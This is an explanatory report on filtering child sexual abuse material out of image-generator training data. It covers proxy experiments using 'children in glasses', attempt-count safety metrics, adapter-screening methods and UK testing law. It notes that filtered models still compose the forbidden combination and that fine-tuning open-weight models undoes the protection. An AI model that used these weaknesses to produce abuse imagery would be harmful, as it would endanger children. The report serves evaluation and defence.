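Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM, but her figures don't establish that. Companies other than Amazon filed about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI filed some 75,000 of them. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those counted as AI-related, other companies filed about 36,000 that year, so their total for six months of 2025 was nearly three times their total for all of 2024. Some of that growth may come from better detection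 or from text-only cases, so it doesn't show how many more images offenders made. The IWF's counts are a better guide to the trend because its analysts assess the images themselves.

### Rules on filtering and disclosure

Most standards for cleaning training data are voluntary, including NIST's advice and the Safety by Design principles. In September 2025 a working group at IEEE, an engineering body that sets technical standards, voted to send a draft recommended practice based on Safety by Design to ballot. If approved, it would give auditors a common standard to check companies against, but it would not be law.

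The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Thorn, which helped draft it, the Code requires signatories to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, so the Code is weaker than a direct legal duty to filter.

Documentation would still give regulators more to examine than a company's answers to a Thorn survey, but how much they learn would depend on how detailed it is. Mistral AI could accurately document that it had filtered all of its data, and a regulator would still need the filter's detection rate for CSAM to know how effective the filtering was. Amazon's first figures would likewise have been misleading without the later count of false positives.

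## Experiments on whether filtering works

The most direct test of filtering would be to train two image generators, one on filtered data and one on the same data unfiltered, and then try to produce CSAM with both. According to Kale and colleagues, only law enforcement may legally try to produce CSAM in this way in the United States. Hotlines such as NCMEC can lawfully hold abuse images, but they cannot test what a model can generate. Police forces may lack the money or technical expertise to run such tests. AI developers say they either test harmless substitutes or avoid such tests.

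Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, note that US law forbids attempts to generate CSAM, whatever their purpose and whether or not they succeed. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, trace an exception for some wholly synthetic images to a 2002 Supreme Court ruling. Such images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. The exception is little help to researchers, because obscenity depends partly on community standards and can't be determined from the image alone, and a generator trained on photographs may reproduce a real face that the researcher doesn't recognize.

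Researchers therefore use proxy concepts. They filter out one half of a harmless combination and see whether the model can still produce the whole.

### Removing children from two datasets

Ana-Maria Creţu and colleagues ran the first direct experiment of this kind in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, posted in December 2025 and accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Thorn had recommended that no training dataset contain both pictures of children and adult sexual content. The team chose to remove the pictures of children, because "person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

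A more drastic option is to remove all images of people from the training data. Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier trained a model this way and could not get it to generate any people. Such filtering would presumably prevent CSAM too, but no commercial generator is limited in this way.

Creţu's team first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in two collections of captioned pictures. Some methods estimated ages from faces, some asked an AI model about the picture, and others searched the caption for words that suggest a child. On CC3M, a carefully captioned collection, the best caption-only method found 58.8% of the child images and the best image-only method found 87.9%. A combination of the two kinds found 93.9%, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the test pictures without children, all of which came from a sample of images containing people.

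The second collection, LAION-Face, consists of pictures from LAION-400M in which software had detected a human face. The same filter caught only 87.3% of the child images in this collection. Another combination caught 92.4% with far fewer false alarms, but it relied on paid commercial services, and the team judged it too expensive to run on the whole dataset. Even the filter they chose took nine days to run on eight high-end processors.

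A filter with a high detection rate can still miss many images. LAION-Face had 34.3 million images available for download, and an estimated 11.9% of them, about 4.1 million, showed children. The filter missed 12.7% of those, or about 519,000.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Estimated share showing children | 7% | 11.9% |
| Share of child images caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
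| Child images left | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Share of the whole dataset removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |

The last row shows that the filter deleted more than a quarter of CC3M to remove the 7% of images that showed children, so roughly three out of four deleted images had no child in them.

### How many attempts it takes

For each dataset, the researchers then trained one model from scratch on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the training images. They used a child wearing glasses as a proxy for CSAM. Like nudity, glasses change a person's appearance and can affect how old the person looks. The filtered data still contained adults in glasses, much as an ordinary web crawl contains adult nudity.

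Paid raters scored each generated picture from −3 (very confident that it did not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it did). A score of 1 or more counted as a success.

Let *r* be the share of attempts that succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1−(1−*r*)^*n*. The paper defines *Q* as the smallest *n* for which this chance reaches 0.95, so a higher *Q* means a safer model.

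For the filtered CC3M model, *Q* was 12. This puts *r* between 22.1%, the lowest rate at which (1−*r*)^12 is at most 0.05, and 23.8%, the rate at which 11 attempts would have been enough. The model still produced a child wearing glasses in nearly a quarter of attempts, even though the filter had removed about 94% of the images of children. For the filtered LAION-Face model, *Q* was 9, which puts *r* between 28% and 31%. When software helped to word the requests, *Q* fell to 9 for the CC3M model and 7 for the LAION-Face model.

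The unfiltered models succeeded sooner, but only by a few attempts, according to Creţu and colleagues. Filtering lowered raters' confidence on the seven-point scale by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model. That is a large drop for a single picture, but it hardly matters to someone who can generate another in seconds.

The paper also suggests that, for a model to be secure, the time an offender needs should exceed some very long period, such as 20 years. If we assume, for illustration, that each attempt takes ten seconds, an offender could make about 63 million attempts in 20 years, and *r* would have to be below one in 21 million. The filtered models have a far higher *r*.

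These figures all describe unmodified models. Modifying open-weight models after training largely undid the protection, even when the filtering had been perfect.

Filtering also made the children in the generated images look older. Raters put their average age at 7.6 years for the unfiltered CC3M model and 15.0 for the filtered one, and the LAION-Face averages were similar (7.4 and 15.4). A plausible reason is that detectors mistake teenagers for adults more often than they miss small children, so most of the children left in the training data were teenagers. Filtering may therefore give younger children some protection, but it does not prevent CSAM, which includes sexual images of 15-year-olds. The paper argues that a realistic aim for filtering is to make models useless to offenders, since even careful raters disagree about whether some pictures show a child.

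### Side effects on ordinary pictures

A generator trained on few images of children may also be worse at depicting subjects that often appear with children. The team tested this for playgrounds, mothers and women in general.

The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing a playground, but the filtered CC3M model did not. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in a playground are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most pictures of playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained.

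Filtering made mothers easier to generate in some cases, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures included a child, which complicates the scene, but raters judged the mothers to be older. The filtered LAION-Face model also showed women and mothers more often in paintings or other stylized images. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings too, but did not measure this.

A standard measure of overall image quality, which averages over many subjects, showed almost none of these changes. A developer who checked only that score could easily conclude that the filter had no drawbacks.

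False alarms cause some of the damage. When the team used a filter with fewer false alarms, the model trained on LAION-Face no longer made mothers look older or women look more stylized. But the same approach on CC3M made playgrounds rarer and mothers more stylized, which the stricter filter had not done. Larger datasets would probably make these subjects easier to generate again, because more examples would remain after filtering. The bias would persist wherever a filter removes one kind of mother or playground more often than another.

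### How much cleaning would be enough?

Kale and colleagues tested compositional generation by training small diffusion models on photographs of celebrities, some with blond hair and others wearing glasses, leaving out every picture that had both. The models could still generate blond people in glasses, but did so reliably only once the amount of training data passed a critical threshold. This gives some hope for partial filtering, because if a filter could reduce the number of examples below such a threshold, it would not have to remove every one.

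The threshold for CSAM is unknown. The position paper lists this among its open problems, along with whether removing, say, 99.9% of the unwanted images would be enough. On LAION-Face, a filter that good would leave about 4,100 pictures of children instead of 519,000. That is less than half of the 9,800 that remained in CC3M, but a dozen attempts were enough there, so 4,100 may still be too many. In a dataset of two billion pictures with CC3M's share of children, the same filter would leave about 140,000. It is also unclear whether the number of remaining images matters more than their share of the data.

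Kale and colleagues want formal guarantees because no finite number of tests can prove that every possible request will fail. They also propose research on models that could learn about children and about adult sexual content but not combine the two. Most existing work on such models requires researchers to generate and inspect images, which the law prevents in this case.

Filtering has worked better on text. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from a dataset and trained language models on the rest. The models resisted sustained attempts to restore that knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models could still use the missing information if the prompt included it.

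The two results are compatible. Knowledge about biological weapons includes specific technical facts that a model can't easily work out from general biology. To generate an image of a child in glasses, a model only has to combine two familiar visual concepts. The text experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering can have lasting effects on an open-weight model, but weak evidence that it can do so for CSAM.

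### What the glasses experiment leaves open

Glasses are an imperfect stand-in. The proxy images showed faces, often without bodies, and any bodies were clothed. CSAM is more complex and might be harder for a model to compose, in which case the experiment understates what filtering can achieve. Mai and colleagues warn more generally that a model may represent the real material differently from any proxy. They call for research into which proxies, if any, support valid conclusions.

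The experiments were also limited in scale. The tested models used an older design and learned from millions of images, while commercial models learn from billions. Creţu and colleagues argue that this makes filtering look more effective than it would be in practice, because more images of children remain after filtering a larger dataset, and training on more data produces a more capable model. The lower *Q* on LAION-Face is consistent with that argument, although the two datasets differ in more than size. However, a large company could afford better detection than a university team, including human review.

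The experiment also tested filtering on its own. If a filter forces someone to make more attempts, a closed-weight provider's other safeguards have more chances to work. As an invented example, suppose that a provider has a 30% chance of detecting each abusive request, independently of the others. Someone who needs three attempts would escape detection about 34% of the time, while someone who needs twelve would escape about 1% of the time. A weak filter might therefore be worth having alongside other defences, though it offers much less to an open-weight model.

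The team did not test the opposite approach, keeping images of children and removing adult sexual content, which several companies appear to prefer. Stable Diffusion 2 is a discouraging precedent. Its developers left out images that a classifier had flagged as explicit, but according to Creţu and colleagues, other researchers later found that the models could still produce sexually explicit pictures. It is unclear whether a more accurate classifier would have prevented this.

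### Auditing without making images

Some researchers have tried to examine models without generating any output. In July 2026 MIT publicized one such method, which Suriyakumar and colleagues had developed with Boston University and Thorn. It screens adapters, small add-on files that specialize an open-weight model for a particular subject or style. A hosting platform could use it to check each adapter before making it public.

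The software attaches the adapter to its base model and feeds in random noise without a text prompt. It records the model's internal signals at successive stages and averages them over many random inputs, but never produces an image. A classifier then compares the average with those of adapters whose purpose is known. The method assumes that an adapter changes these signals in a way that reflects what it has learned.

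Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this method on real CSAM adapters, which they accessed through authorized organizations without handling any abuse images. It identified all the CSAM adapters for each of three base models (18, 34 and 74). It wrongly flagged less than 1% of harmless adapters for two of the base models and 4.2% for the third, where security constraints limited the team to four random inputs instead of 512. It also flagged a few adapters for adult pornography. Some of these may have been flagged correctly, since their makers could have included CSAM in the training images.

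The WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reports "100 percent accuracy", but the samples are too small for that figure to mean much. If the true detection rate were only 85%, the method would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty. The paper itself does not claim near-perfect detection in real use. On a platform with 100,000 new adapters a month, even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,000 wrongly flagged files.

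The method detects whether somebody trained an adapter directly on CSAM. The press release also describes it as a way to determine whether a model can produce CSAM, but the published tests do not cover base models that can combine children with adult sexual content without such training. The method is therefore promising for platforms, but it can't yet show a developer whether a filter has worked.

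*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which works without running the model. The researchers treat an adapter as a set of changes to the base model's tables of numbers. For each table, they calculate the leading singular vector, which is roughly the direction in which the adapter changes the model's output most. They found that this direction depends on what the adapter learned, and hardly at all on the technical choices made in training it.

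The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, used only harmless adapters. The method scored 0.993 at telling apart adapters trained on faces of children, youths and adults, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same detector did not confidently misclassify any of 627 adapters unrelated to age. The researchers did not test an adapter that combined children with sexual content, so their results do not show how well the method would find one.

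### Permission to test

In November 2025 the British government announced a change in the law that would let "authorised testers", including technology firms and child safety charities, check before release whether a model can generate CSAM (BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). A speaker told the House of Lords that month that, under the existing law, anyone who created illegal images during a test could face prosecution (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)).

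The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect that June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police by the law firm DWF. Section 111 contains the "technology testing defence", which lets the government authorize organizations to test for both CSAM and NCII. The Act also makes it a crime to possess a model optimized to produce CSAM. Ministers can permit organizations to hold such models for testing, according to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

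Authorized testers will have to meet safety conditions. In a paper for the UK Parliament, the government reserved the power to create a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, for testers who seriously break them. This caution is reasonable because a successful test produces the material the law exists to prevent, and that material may depict a real child.

Mai and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the defence was not yet in operation. The United States has no equivalent, but Kale and colleagues have urged policymakers to let vetted institutions run limited, secure tests.

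Mai and colleagues want authorized organizations to repeat proxy experiments on real material once the British scheme is running. This could establish whether a result about glasses predicts anything about CSAM. Testers would need more than access to finished commercial models, however, because measuring a filter's effect requires two models that differ only in the filtering. A company that filters its data has little reason to train the unfiltered one.
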